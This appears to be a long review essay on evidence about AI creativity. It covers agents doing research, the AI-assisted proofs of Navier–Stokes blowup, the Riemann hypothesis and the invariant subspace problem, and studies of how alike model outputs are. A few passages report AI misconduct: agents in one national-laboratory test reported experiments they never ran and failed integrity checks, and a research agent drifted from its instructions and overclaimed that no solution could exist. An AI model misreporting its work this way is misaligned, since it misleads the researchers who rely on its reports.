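If the expert took 40 hours to reach a result that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, equivalent to reaching the expert's 40-hour result in about 17 hours. The margin of error ranges from 1.15 to 4.37, so the advantage could be slight or very large. The model's runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs, mostly because the experts' time is expensive.

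The human standard was the best attempt on each problem, which means the best of about three people, since 24 experts were spread over eight problems. The experts could not use AI to design experiments, which many researchers now do. Claude Opus 5.5 refused one problem, but its score hardly changes (2.25) when everyone is compared on the other seven.

Jaffe and Sherburn also checked whether the models' solutions were new. They had Claude Fable 5.0 sort 540 of them into four classes: tuned versions of a known recipe, new combinations of known parts, solutions that changed a known part, and solutions with a part not found in the literature. None of the models' or experts' solutions fell into the last class. Of the experts' solutions, 20 percent were tuned versions, 72 percent were combinations and 8 percent changed a known part. The test therefore shows both models and experts doing what Boden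 calls combination and exploration, with the models doing it faster. It gives no evidence about invention, which a 40-hour problem with a fixed score probably seldom requires.

Most real research has no such score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four of the problems, the multiplier of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance. The comparison is also unfair to the model, because the experts could see the scoring.

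Models may do well here because they have read so much AI research. Rowstron and Chadha (2026) of ARIA, a British government research funder, tried to test models on scientific laws that nobody had written about. For *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, they built five simulated worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal inference. Each has about five hidden rules that differ from those on Earth. In their system, called Albert, one agent proposes several hypotheses, another picks the one most worth testing, and a third runs the experiment on simulated instruments. The cycle repeats for up to 24 hours or until the system submits a theory.

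GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world, and Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the causal world, Gemini 3.5 Flash found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics, and some rules there were missed by every model. The scoring was generous because it took the best of three runs and did not penalize false rules.

No people took this test, so it does not show whether scientists would have found the missing rules. But the models worked out at least some unfamiliar laws by experiment, which is evidence against the claim that a model can only rework laws it has already read.

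### When the first idea fails

Experiments often go badly, and a researcher then has to find a better test or a different idea. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that agents did this badly. The study gave an agent, Claude Opus 4.8, the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was how to detect when new data in a table no longer resembles the data a model was trained on. The agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model and further money for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

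They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own first approaches. The agents did all the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing environments. But the agents gave up promising ideas after weak tests on small, hand-picked or artificial data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agent working on tables rejected six approaches within fourteen hours and never changed course again, though it had 110 hours left. It argued instead that no such detector could exist, which Viet Nguyen, the author who graded it, called "a huge leap".

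Kirgis and colleagues list five recurring failures. The agents misjudged what makes research publishable, responded uncreatively to design flaws, kept pursuing dead ends, managed time and money badly, and drifted from their instructions. The last two have little to do with creativity. When a reviewer program criticized the design, the agents usually added caveats or narrowed their claims instead of designing a better experiment. David Africa, who graded the personas paper, observed that the agent's hypotheses became "narrower and less interesting" as it discarded earlier ones.

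The team could not agree on the underlying cause. Some suspected a lack of creativity. Another possible cause was functional fixedness, the psychologists' term for the difficulty people have in seeing the tack box in Duncker's experiment as anything but a container. A second run on the tables question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had nearly all the same problems.

The study covers only two papers. The graders knew that a machine had written the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The original authors had also spent months on their projects. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of human control, which might have influenced their interpretation. Their judgment of the papers' quality still seems sound, because the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted either paper.

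If agents abandon good ideas too soon, making them persist should help. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) tests this in a system called Station, where six agents choose their own directions and read each other's results. Three ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, two on Claude Opus 4.8 and one on GPT-5.5. A supervising agent made each of them commit to a direction for a minimum period. At regular intervals, the agents also had to consider whether human researchers would find their work important.

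Du and Chung gave the agents the questions behind three papers from ICLR, another leading AI conference, but withheld the results and blocked the agents' internet access. They had already divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 parts, and they counted how many the agents rediscovered. They compared Station with two other research systems, which had the same amount of time for experiments.

| Question | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 |
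|---|---|---|---|
| How a game-playing program plans ahead | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Hidden regularities in a language model's output | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| How small networks remember over time | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |

AI Scientist-v2 ran on the same three models, one at a time, so the way the agents were organized made a very large difference. Persistence explains only part of that difference. Without the supervisor and the regular pauses, Station's score on the planning question fell from 75.8 to 57.9 percent, still far above the other systems. The models may have seen the planning paper in training, since it dates from 2025, but that cannot explain Station's lead, because the same models recovered little of the paper in AI Scientist-v2.

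Station's agents usually found the early results and missed the deeper explanations. They discovered, for example, that the game-playing program represents its future moves, but not that it plans both forward from its position and backward from its goal. They did worst on the question that left them the most freedom. A count of rediscoveries leaves out any good findings that the original authors missed, and no human team tried the same questions. Du and Chung conclude that a substantial gap remains, partly because the agents put a lot of work into directions that researchers would find unpromising.

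### Judging the result

Nearly all of these studies find models weak at interpreting experiments, which takes judgment, whereas a computer can check every step of an AI's proof. In TasteVal, the strongest experts first measured how much a score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it had no good way to tell a real gain from luck.

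The social scientists in Li and colleagues' study also used evidence more selectively than the models. After both groups received the true patterns, the scientists revised their theories most where their predictions had been most wrong. The models changed their theories by 42 percent more on average, but the size of the change was unrelated to how wrong their predictions had been.

Maier reports that agents in the society of 936 treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that no effect existed in 68 percent of the 552 abstracts that reported such a result. Human researchers also make this mistake. Other errors were stranger. For example, agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service and described the graph as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

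The agents were much better critics when they could run the code. Reviewers that only read the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. One agent turned 276 such criticisms into programs and ran them on the original data. Of the 156 that reviewers had called major, 77 overturned the study's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. Reading alone did not show which of the major criticisms were right.

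There is reason to distrust research scores from model judges. *ScientistTwo* (2026) describes its system as an expert-level research agent and reports that 72.1 percent of the system's papers met a high acceptance standard, according to an automated reviewer from Stanford. Kirgis and colleagues' agents used the same reviewer, which was the most lenient of their tools and recommended accepting early drafts of the papers that the human authors later rejected.

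Models change faster than researchers can study them. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that a limitation measured on one model is evidence about that model on that date. The compute multiplier in TasteVal has doubled about every three months since December 2025, and most of the failures described here come from models older than Claude Opus 5.5.

Le Fil IA's *Neuf agents d'IA testés en recherche autonome sur des questions ouvertes* (2026) describes a test in which nine agents worked on open questions from American national laboratories. It is a machine-written French summary of a news report, so its figures need some caution. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, did best, but none of the 135 submissions met all the experts' requirements. The most common fault was failing an integrity check, as 114 of the papers did, rather than a shortage of ideas. Several agents had reported experiments that they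 never ran.

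## Open mathematical problems solved with AI

Reviewers in the studies of research ideas often disagreed about which ideas were good. Mathematics largely avoids that difficulty because a proof is either correct or not, and a computer can now check it. A model also can't have memorized the solution to an open problem, as it might have with a riddle, because no solution existed. Solving an open problem fits the standard definition of creativity well, since the answer is new and mathematicians wanted it.

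Between September and December 2026, three famous problems fell, one of them in two versions.

| Published in 2026 | Question | Answer | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September | Can a fluid under a smooth outside force reach infinite speed? (Navier–Stokes) | Yes | About 10,000 OpenAI agents |
| 20 November | Can it do so without an outside force? | Yes | Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, with heavy use of AI |
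| 20 November | Is the Riemann hypothesis, about prime numbers, true? | Yes | Alpöge, with Claude |
| 2 December | Does every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space have an invariant subspace? | No | An internal Claude model |

### How a computer checks a proof

All four proofs exist in Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which the computer accepts a theorem only if every step follows from earlier steps or from a few standard axioms. Mathematicians have always had to recheck their work because one tiny error can invalidate a finished argument. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents Lean as a way to avoid this repeated checking.

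People still have to confirm that the theorem stated in the code is the one they meant to prove. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already checked the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the day after its release. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement, and several separately written programs had accepted the proof.

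A Lean proof does not show that a written proof published with it is correct. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), a digest of mathematicians' reactions, describes a paper by three researchers who found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to its written one. The theorem stands, but anyone who studies the written proof for its ideas is reading a different argument from the one the computer checked.

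A checker also makes up for a weakness seen in the riddle tests, where models often wrote down the right answer and then chose another. In mathematics, a system can produce many arguments and use Lean to reject the faulty ones, so poor judgement wastes computing time instead of leading the system to choose a wrong argument. But Lean can't be used to decide which unfinished ideas deserve more work, and people supplied some of that judgement in these cases.

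### Fluids that reach infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The open question was whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed after a finite time. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. One version allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid.

The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had a plan for building such a flow. Terence Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, explains it with a general equation, N(u) = f, where u is the flow, f is the outside force and N stands for the laws of motion. Adding a small, rapid ripple v to the flow requires some extra force g:

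N(u + v) = f + g

The ripple must fit the existing flow so well that N(u + v) is almost the same as N(u), which keeps g tiny. Each later round adds a finer ripple, without end. Tao (2026) notes that the existing flow amplifies each new ripple exponentially, so the ripple takes over just before the blowup. With invented numbers, if each round doubled the added speed and cut the extra force tenfold, the speed would grow without limit while the total force stayed below 1.12 times the first round's force. The force must also stay smooth, which is much harder. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had only achieved blowup with a rougher force.

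Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Buckmaster, of New York University, used several language models to extend the plan to a smooth force for three simpler sets of equations. Buckmaster credits the plan to the two earlier mathematicians, not to himself, Alpöge or a language model. They posted their work hours before OpenAI announced the full forced result, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026).

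Torres (2026) reports in *Navier-Stokes provenance dispute, Fields Medalists declaration, AI peer review* that OpenAI's proof took 10,000 agents 88 hours. If every agent worked throughout, that is 880,000 hours, or about a century of nonstop work for one agent. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the forced version of the Navier-Stokes problem after hearing of his unpublished work, and he asked whether the drafts he typed into OpenAI's coding tool reached the model. OpenAI denies having seen his work.

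The dispute affects how much credit the model should get for the approach. By Buckmaster's account, OpenAI's team began with the unforced problem and tried its model on easier problems first, so people partly guided the work. In any case, the idea of using an outside force to produce a blowup had already been published. The agents added a way to make it work for the full equations with a smooth force. In Boden's terms, this is exploratory creativity on a problem that had stumped experts.

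The unforced proof from November is the stronger result, and it also followed a known route. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, calls this route one of the expected paths. The method is to compute an approximate flow that repeats its own pattern at smaller and smaller scales, then prove that an exact solution lies close to it.

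### The Riemann hypothesis

There are 78,498 prime numbers below a million. A standard formula predicts 78,628, an error of 130. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is equivalent to the claim that such errors never grow much faster than the square root of the upper limit, which is 1,000 for a million. Riemann stated it in terms of the points where the zeta function equals zero.

Claude had already failed once to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, when people at Anthropic asked it to try in August. According to Scientific American, Claude tried 650 ideas that did not work and handed the vetting to 60 other agents, and the attempt unintentionally raised the proven minimum share of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros that lie on the critical line, where Riemann conjectured they all lie, to 67.2 percent. The number theorist James Maynard saw no pathway from those methods to the hypothesis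 itself.

The November proof seems to have come by another route. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account at length. The proof descends from an argument by Sergei Stepanov about a parallel problem, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers and mathematicians have long had a proof. In simplified form, Stepanov limits a number of points N by building a polynomial that is zero at all of them, m times over at each. A polynomial cannot have more zeros than its degree D, so

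N ≤ D/m

A polynomial of degree 1,000 can have at most 100 zeros that are each repeated ten times, and the limit falls as the number of repetitions rises. Differentiating a polynomial is a way to test for repeated zeros, but there is no obvious way to differentiate whole numbers, so the argument had not carried over to them.

The new proof replaces the repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift is an established tool that turns one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge says Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts for a sum over primes up to X, with each lift replacing one repetition. For primes up to a million, that means about a thousand lifts. Alpöge expected this one line to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs."

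Alpöge chose the problem. He and Claude first combined two very different ideas in a simplified setting, and he then guided the work to the corresponding real setting, where Claude "far outpaced" him. His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result that he used as a starting point, to 16 November.

The announced proof otherwise used mostly familiar mathematics. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that derive the hypothesis from it. The estimate relies on theta lifts and other established tools of modern number theory. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thought the argument drew on most of the field's work from the last 50 years.

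### A rule with no fixed part

An operator is a linear rule for moving the points of a space. In any finite number of complex dimensions, every operator maps at least one line into itself, just as a turning globe keeps its axis in place, and mathematicians use these lines to break complicated operators into simple ones. The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than the zero point and the whole space, into itself.

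Leading specialists had argued that the answer to the invariant subspace problem was yes. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof in 2013 and withdrew it after other mathematicians found a gap within days. Per Enflo, who had found a counterexample in a more general kind of space, claimed a proof for Hilbert spaces in 2023. Claude's five-page paper constructs an operator for which the answer is no.

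The construction is a limit of operators built from larger and larger finite blocks. Each block sends every vector to zero if applied enough times. On 5 November, while working on the proof, Claude read a construction from OpenAI's October result on an easier version of the question. OpenAI had kept the blocks apart with projections that commute with the operator. Any such projection marks out an invariant subspace, so that design could not answer the full question. Claude instead linked copies of the same block with small perturbations, and had its proof by 14 November. Anthropic's researchers then confirmed the proof and helped improve the writing.

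Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) rebuilt the Lean proof independently, ran three checkers on it, and confirmed that the statement concerns Hilbert spaces and not the more general spaces where mathematicians already knew the answer. The claimed counterexample is the clearest case of a model supplying the decisive step, which was a change to a month-old construction. In Boden's terms, that change is again exploration, or a combination of the construction with a new way of joining its parts.

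### Insight or sheer volume

In a March interview, before the proof, Tao said that mathematicians valued the Riemann hypothesis so highly because solving it would need either "a new type of mathematics" or a new connection between separate areas (quoted in Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). In Boden's scheme, the first would be transformational creativity and the second combinational. What mathematicians have extracted from the proof so far looks more like a connection, between Stepanov's argument and theta lifts. The long chain of lifts might change the rules of the subject if it turns out to be a general substitute for differentiating whole numbers, but Williams reports that the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to tell.

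No computer could have proved the hypothesis by checking cases, because the zeta function has infinitely many zeros. Suspicion of brute force therefore concerns the search through arguments and the length of the proof. The Lean proof ran to 17 million lines, and Torres notes that written versions exceeded 250,000 pages. Five days after the release, a version of about 76,000 lines appeared, and *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) links to checks that confirmed it. The shorter version is less than a two-hundredth of the original length, so most of that length came from how the proof was written out, not from the mathematics.

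Even so, nobody has yet produced a complete proof that people can read. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, a draft written with the help of three AI systems, reduces the hard estimate to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but leaves out the arithmetic bound it depends on. Both lack the hard estimate, which is where a new idea would most likely be. *Society of AI Scientists, GRH Polymath, literature tools benchmarked* (Torres, 2026) describes a group project to extract a readable proof from the code.

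Mathematicians disagree about how long that will take. Alpöge expects "massive" simplification, probably soon, while the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Torres cites, expects that distilling the ideas will take years. Tao ranks the November results by how well people have "digested" them, with the Riemann proof last. He regards solving a problem as a stand-in for the real goal of understanding. In early September Tao (2026) worried that a mostly AI-generated solution to Navier–Stokes could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. Torres reports that soon afterwards 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, signed a declaration that AI companies' focus on benchmarks was "severely misaligned" with the aims of the subject.

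These complaints are mostly about the proofs' value, not their novelty. The Riemann proof completely serves the purpose of establishing that a result is true, but it only partly serves the purpose of teaching mathematicians something until someone explains it. The proof is equally new whichever purpose matters more. The invariant subspace paper is only five pages long.

### What the solved problems refute

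These results refute the claim that language models cannot produce work that is both new and correct at the level of experts. They are also hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on creativity, such as the limit of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 proposed in one theoretical argument about next-token prediction, because a correct proof of a famous conjecture scores near the top for both novelty and value.

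People chose the strategy for the forced Navier–Stokes problem, but the chain of theta lifts and the linked blocks came from Claude, according to the people involved. Human creativity is therefore a poor explanation for all of these results. A better defense of a creativity ceiling is that no proof was a single answer from a model working alone, because the systems had long searches, other people's results and a checker. There could still be a limit on what a model can create in one unaided answer, but these proofs contradict a limit on what anyone can do with a language model.

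Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that the Riemann hypothesis answers the reasonable suspicion that AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it. He says people had named the hypothesis in advance as a warning sign. According to Yudkowsky, forecasters still expected a solution in 2035 a week before it was solved, and Williams reports that Tao had recently suggested 2050.

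These successes are much weaker evidence of how often models succeed. The 650 failed ideas behind the August result are a rare published count of failures, and nobody can calculate a success rate without such counts. In an article that Torres summarizes, Konstantin Kakaes of *Quanta Magazine* contrasts Alpöge's guided work with hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. But readers cannot tell from a list of solved problems how many others the company's models failed to solve.

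There is also no matched group of people to compare with Claude. Mathematicians worked on the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, and Claude started with what they had published. The closest human comparison is a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo wrote without AI. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted it on the day of Alpöge's announcement, a year earlier than planned, and about eight hours later he reported that readers using AI models had found problems in it. One person's unfinished draft doesn't show what a well-funded team of number theorists might have done with the same computing power.

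People also posed all of these problems, whose importance was already settled. In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many say chess and Go have been. But chess has fixed rules and a fixed goal, while mathematicians keep deciding what to ask next. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, urges them to keep making that choice instead of waiting to see what AI does to the field. Claude's August result is a small exception because nobody had asked for it, but it made progress on a question number theorists had long been asking.

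## Measurements of how alike model outputs are

Repetition matters more for stories, slogans and product ideas, whose value depends partly on being different from others, than for mathematical proofs. A theorem needs only one proof, so it doesn't matter whether other attempts would have produced the same one. Tests that score one answer at a time cannot detect repetition.

Suppose one person in a hundred thinks of grinding a brick into red pigment. A test that scores originality by how rare an answer is among people will rate that idea highly. If a model gives it in ninety conversations out of a hundred, all ninety answers get the high score, although they repeat one idea. GPT-5.4 came close to this with "quasar" in its lists of unrelated words. Researchers call the similarity of answers, within one model or across several, homogeneity. They use "mode collapse" for cases where a model's answers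 concentrate on a few likely ones although many others would do.

### Distances between models and between people

Most measures of homogeneity use the same embedding distance as the Divergent Association Task, but between whole answers instead of single words. Similarity is 1 minus this distance, and researchers average it over many pairs of answers, which can come from one model, different models or different people.

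Wenger and Kenett compared the similarity of models' answers with that of people's in *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026), and give the details in their 2025 preprint, *We're Different, We're the Same*. They gave 102 people recruited online and 22 models available in 2024 three creativity tests: the Alternative Uses Task, the unrelated-words task and Forward Flow. In Forward Flow, a participant starts from a word such as "candle" and keeps writing the next word that comes to mind, up to 20 words. For the statistics, they used only seven of the models, each from a different developer, so that models with a common origin could not inflate the similarity.

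| Test | Average distance between models | Average distance between people |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward Flow | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individually, the models' answers were about as original as people's, slightly more original on two of the tests and slightly less original on Forward Flow.

Models tend to describe each use at greater length than people do, and that alone could make their answers look alike. Wenger and Kenett therefore reworded the prompt until the lengths roughly matched. In a stricter check, they compared only the one-word uses. The gap in variety shrank but remained, with scores of 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people. They also compared their online volunteers with people who had taken the tests in person before chatbots were common, and the two groups' answers were about equally varied.

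Random answers would also score very well on this measure. Neuroscience News' *AI "Creativity" is More Predictable Than Human Thought* reports that raising the temperature made the models' answers more varied but soon turned them into gibberish that didn't fit the task.

### Everyday requests and the "Artificial Hivemind"

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied real user requests, which seldom resemble test tasks such as listing uses for a fork. They took 37,426 short English queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations and kept the 26,070 that have many good answers. They then gave 100 of these to 25 models, 50 times each, at a temperature of 1.

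In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity among one model's 50 answers to a query was above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. For reference, Jiang and colleagues reported a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 between answers to unrelated queries. Some answers matched word for word. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Models from different developers also overlapped. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o shared several phrases in their descriptions of a line of iPhone cases.

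The best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. When Jiang and colleagues plotted all 1,250 answers in two dimensions, they saw a large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". They concluded that using several models instead of one may add less variety than people expect.

### The re-analysis of September 2026

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, checked the main results, partly on answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. They checked the metaphors first. A flat chart shows only two of an embedding's many dimensions, and in their own experiment with 15 newer models, those two captured only 25 to 41 percent of the variation. Three clustering methods applied to the full data all found more than two clusters.

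They also had a language model, Claude Fable 5, record what each answer compared time to. Among the newer models, 80.5 percent of answers compared it to a river and 13.6 percent to a weaver. Sculptors and pickpockets were more common than weavers. Some answers offered several metaphors, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent. In 2,150 of the answers that Jiang and colleagues collected, a river appeared in 90.2 percent and weaving in 3.3 percent.

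The two-cluster description is therefore wrong, but a set of answers with one dominant metaphor and many rare ones is no more varied. Time also favors the hivemind claim more than most topics would, since it was among the least varied of the 12 that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. It is unclear whether people's answers would be more varied, because the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect answers from people online, but they suspected that a language model had written most of them and did not use them as a baseline.

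Their second objection is that the baseline uses pairs of answers to unrelated questions. Such answers share no topic or vocabulary, so almost any two answers to the same question will look similar by comparison. A better baseline is a pair of answers that respond to the same question with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues identified such pairs by having Claude Fable 5 sort the answers by idea and, separately, by grouping the answers' embeddings.

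| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same question, different ideas (sorted by Claude) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same question, different ideas (grouped by embedding) | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same question, any ideas | – | 61% |

The last row gives Jiang and colleagues' figure for a sampling method designed to increase variety. A similarity of 0.8 is weak evidence that two answers contain the same idea, since between a fifth and a third of the pairs with different ideas exceed it. But answers to the same question exceed it two to three times as often, so a smaller effect remains. The effect may be somewhat larger than the table suggests, because the pairs with different ideas also came from models, and any style that models share would raise the baseline too. One version of Jiang and colleagues' paper already describes the unrelated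 pairs as only a reference for the scale.

A third measure counts how many different models produced the 50 most similar answers to a query. Jiang and colleagues found that the number was about eight. It would be one if every model had its own distinct answers, and about 22 if the models were indistinguishable. The number for 25 people is unknown, so the measure has no human baseline.

Jiang and colleagues had also argued that developers need to preserve variety during training, because the sampling method they tried made little difference. Schaeffer and colleagues responded by simply rewording the request in five ways, for example by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five generally raised the measured variety. Under the best rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent of the answers that Claude could classify. But the number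 of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, the share of answers that Claude could not classify roughly doubled, and nobody checked whether the answers were still good.

Other results also suggest prompting helps only partly. When Wenger and Kenett told models to be bold and promised them $200 for the highest score, the average distance between models on the uses task rose from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the 0.738 between people. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that prompts could make individual ideas more novel, but different models' answers stayed alike.

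The evidence that model outputs are alike is stronger for creativity tests than for everyday requests, because Wenger and Kenett compared models with humans on creativity tests and nobody has yet done so for everyday requests.

### Similar meaning in different words

Embeddings can be used to score the similarity of two texts as a single number, but people may not agree with that score. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight people rated 90 pairs of answers. Their judgments of similarity in meaning had a correlation of 0.42 with the embedding's scores and 0.61 with those of a method that matched the answers sentence by sentence. The embedding's scores barely reflected form, such as length and the use of lists. One pair scored 0.85 for similarity, but people rated it 2 out of 5.

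Qiu and colleagues then compared 18 models on 25 measures, using a score that allows for how much each model varies from one answer to the next:

N = (random distance − distance between models) / (random distance − distance within a model)

The random distance is the average for pairs drawn from all the answers to all the prompts. N is 1 if answers from two models differ no more than two answers from the same model do, and 0 if they differ as much as random pairs. With the embedding, the distance was 0.895 for random pairs, 0.176 for answers from different models and 0.101 for answers from the same model, so N is 0.719/0.794, or about 0.91. With a measure of shared word sequences, N was only 0.34. So the models expressed similar content in clearly different words. The similar content is the greater concern for a reader who wants a new idea.

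How much models appear to be converging also depends on the task used to measure it. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. On the uses task, the average distance between models from different companies fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the everyday queries that Jiang and colleagues had collected, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Each model answered each prompt once, and the study embedded each answer as a whole.

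Qiu and colleagues followed five families of models from 2024 to 2026 and also found some convergence in overall meaning. But of the 21 measures on which the distance between models changed significantly, 14 showed the models moving apart. The trend within models was clearer. On 17 of 22 measures, each model's answers became more similar to one another. A user who asks the same model twice is therefore more likely than before to get similar replies, but it is uncertain whether switching to another company's model adds less variety than it used to.

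### Web pages

The same pattern appears in visual design. For *Design Creativity Bench* (Rusia, Bhole and colleagues, 2026), 15 recent models designed web pages from 160 briefs. The briefs came in 80 pairs, each asking for the same kind of page, such as an account settings page, for two different products, and they left the layout and style open. A program compared two designs section by section and scored their distinctiveness, where 0 means identical. Rusia and colleagues trained it to ignore changes of text, color and spacing and to respond to changes of layout. Given one pair of designs that they considered distinct and one that they did not, it ranked the two pairs correctly about 85 percent of the time.

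| Measure | Models | Human designers |
|---|---|---|
| Originality (distance from other models' designs for the same brief) | 0.592 | 0.764 |
| Creative range (distance between the two designs for a pair of briefs) | 0.581 | 0.902 |
| Appropriateness (share of the brief's requirements met) | 93.4–99.2% | 98.0% |

The models almost always produced what the brief required, so the similarity is among good answers. GPT-6 Astra scored highest for originality, at 0.646, and lowest for creative range, at 0.472. Its style was unlike its competitors', but it used that style for nearly everything.

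The human score of 0.764 measures how far the human designs were from the models' designs, not from one another, and any design outside a tight group will be far from it. The human score of 0.902 may compare the work of two different designers, while each model is compared with itself. The designers also adapted examples from public design libraries, so their variety partly reflects the variety of the libraries. Rusia and colleagues all work for Kombai, which sells AI design tools and has a commercial interest in showing that general models repeat themselves. Sameness is also not always a fault in a settings page, because users find a familiar layout easier to use. Still, the gap in creative range is so wide that these problems probably do not explain all of it.

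### Characters called Elara

Names are easier to count than ideas, and a count needs no embedding. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories in four languages from 20 models, mostly smaller and cheaper ones. They calculated the chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories have the same name:

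chance = Σ c(c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

N is the number of characters, c is the number with a particular name, and the sum runs over all names. If four of ten characters are called Elara and the other six names are all different, the chance is (4 × 3)/(10 × 9), or about 13 percent.

The average was 7.3 percent when the models chose names freely. A model's most common name, often Elara or Elias, went to more than a fifth of its characters. Parents' choices of names vary much more. Leo was the most common name in both the models' French stories and French birth records, but 16.6 percent of the characters had it, compared with 0.7 percent of the babies. Models that reasoned before writing repeated names at least as often as those that did not.

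Asking the models to avoid clichéd names had no significant effect. Forbidding each model's 20 favorite names cut the chance of a match by about three quarters, but new favorites appeared. Gemma, one of Google's open models, used "Hemlock" 44 times, and Llama 3.3, which had rarely named its characters before, used "Zorvath" 78 times. The share of characters with real first names in the English stories fell from 52 to 20 percent. A program that kept a running count and rejected names that had become common did much better. It reduced the chance of a match to 0.4 percent, and the names stayed fairly natural.

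The success of a simple count helps explain why the problem doesn't show in single answers. A novelist who has already named a character Elara will probably choose another name for the next book, but a model starting a new conversation has no record of the thousands of other stories it has written. Its first choice of name is reasonable in each story. Three readers who compared single stories without knowing how the names were chosen showed no significant preference for those with rarer names, though the sample was very small.

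### Groups that use the same tool

When people use models for ideas, their own work can become more alike, as Doshi and Hauser found with short stories. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) reported a more extreme case in *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming* (*Nature Human Behaviour*). One task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Among people who used ChatGPT, 94 percent of the ideas overlapped with others, and nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". People who worked without ChatGPT all had different ideas. The 94 percent figure comes from one task, so it is not a general rate, but the earlier results on stories and on people who took turns with GPT-4o also showed greater similarity.

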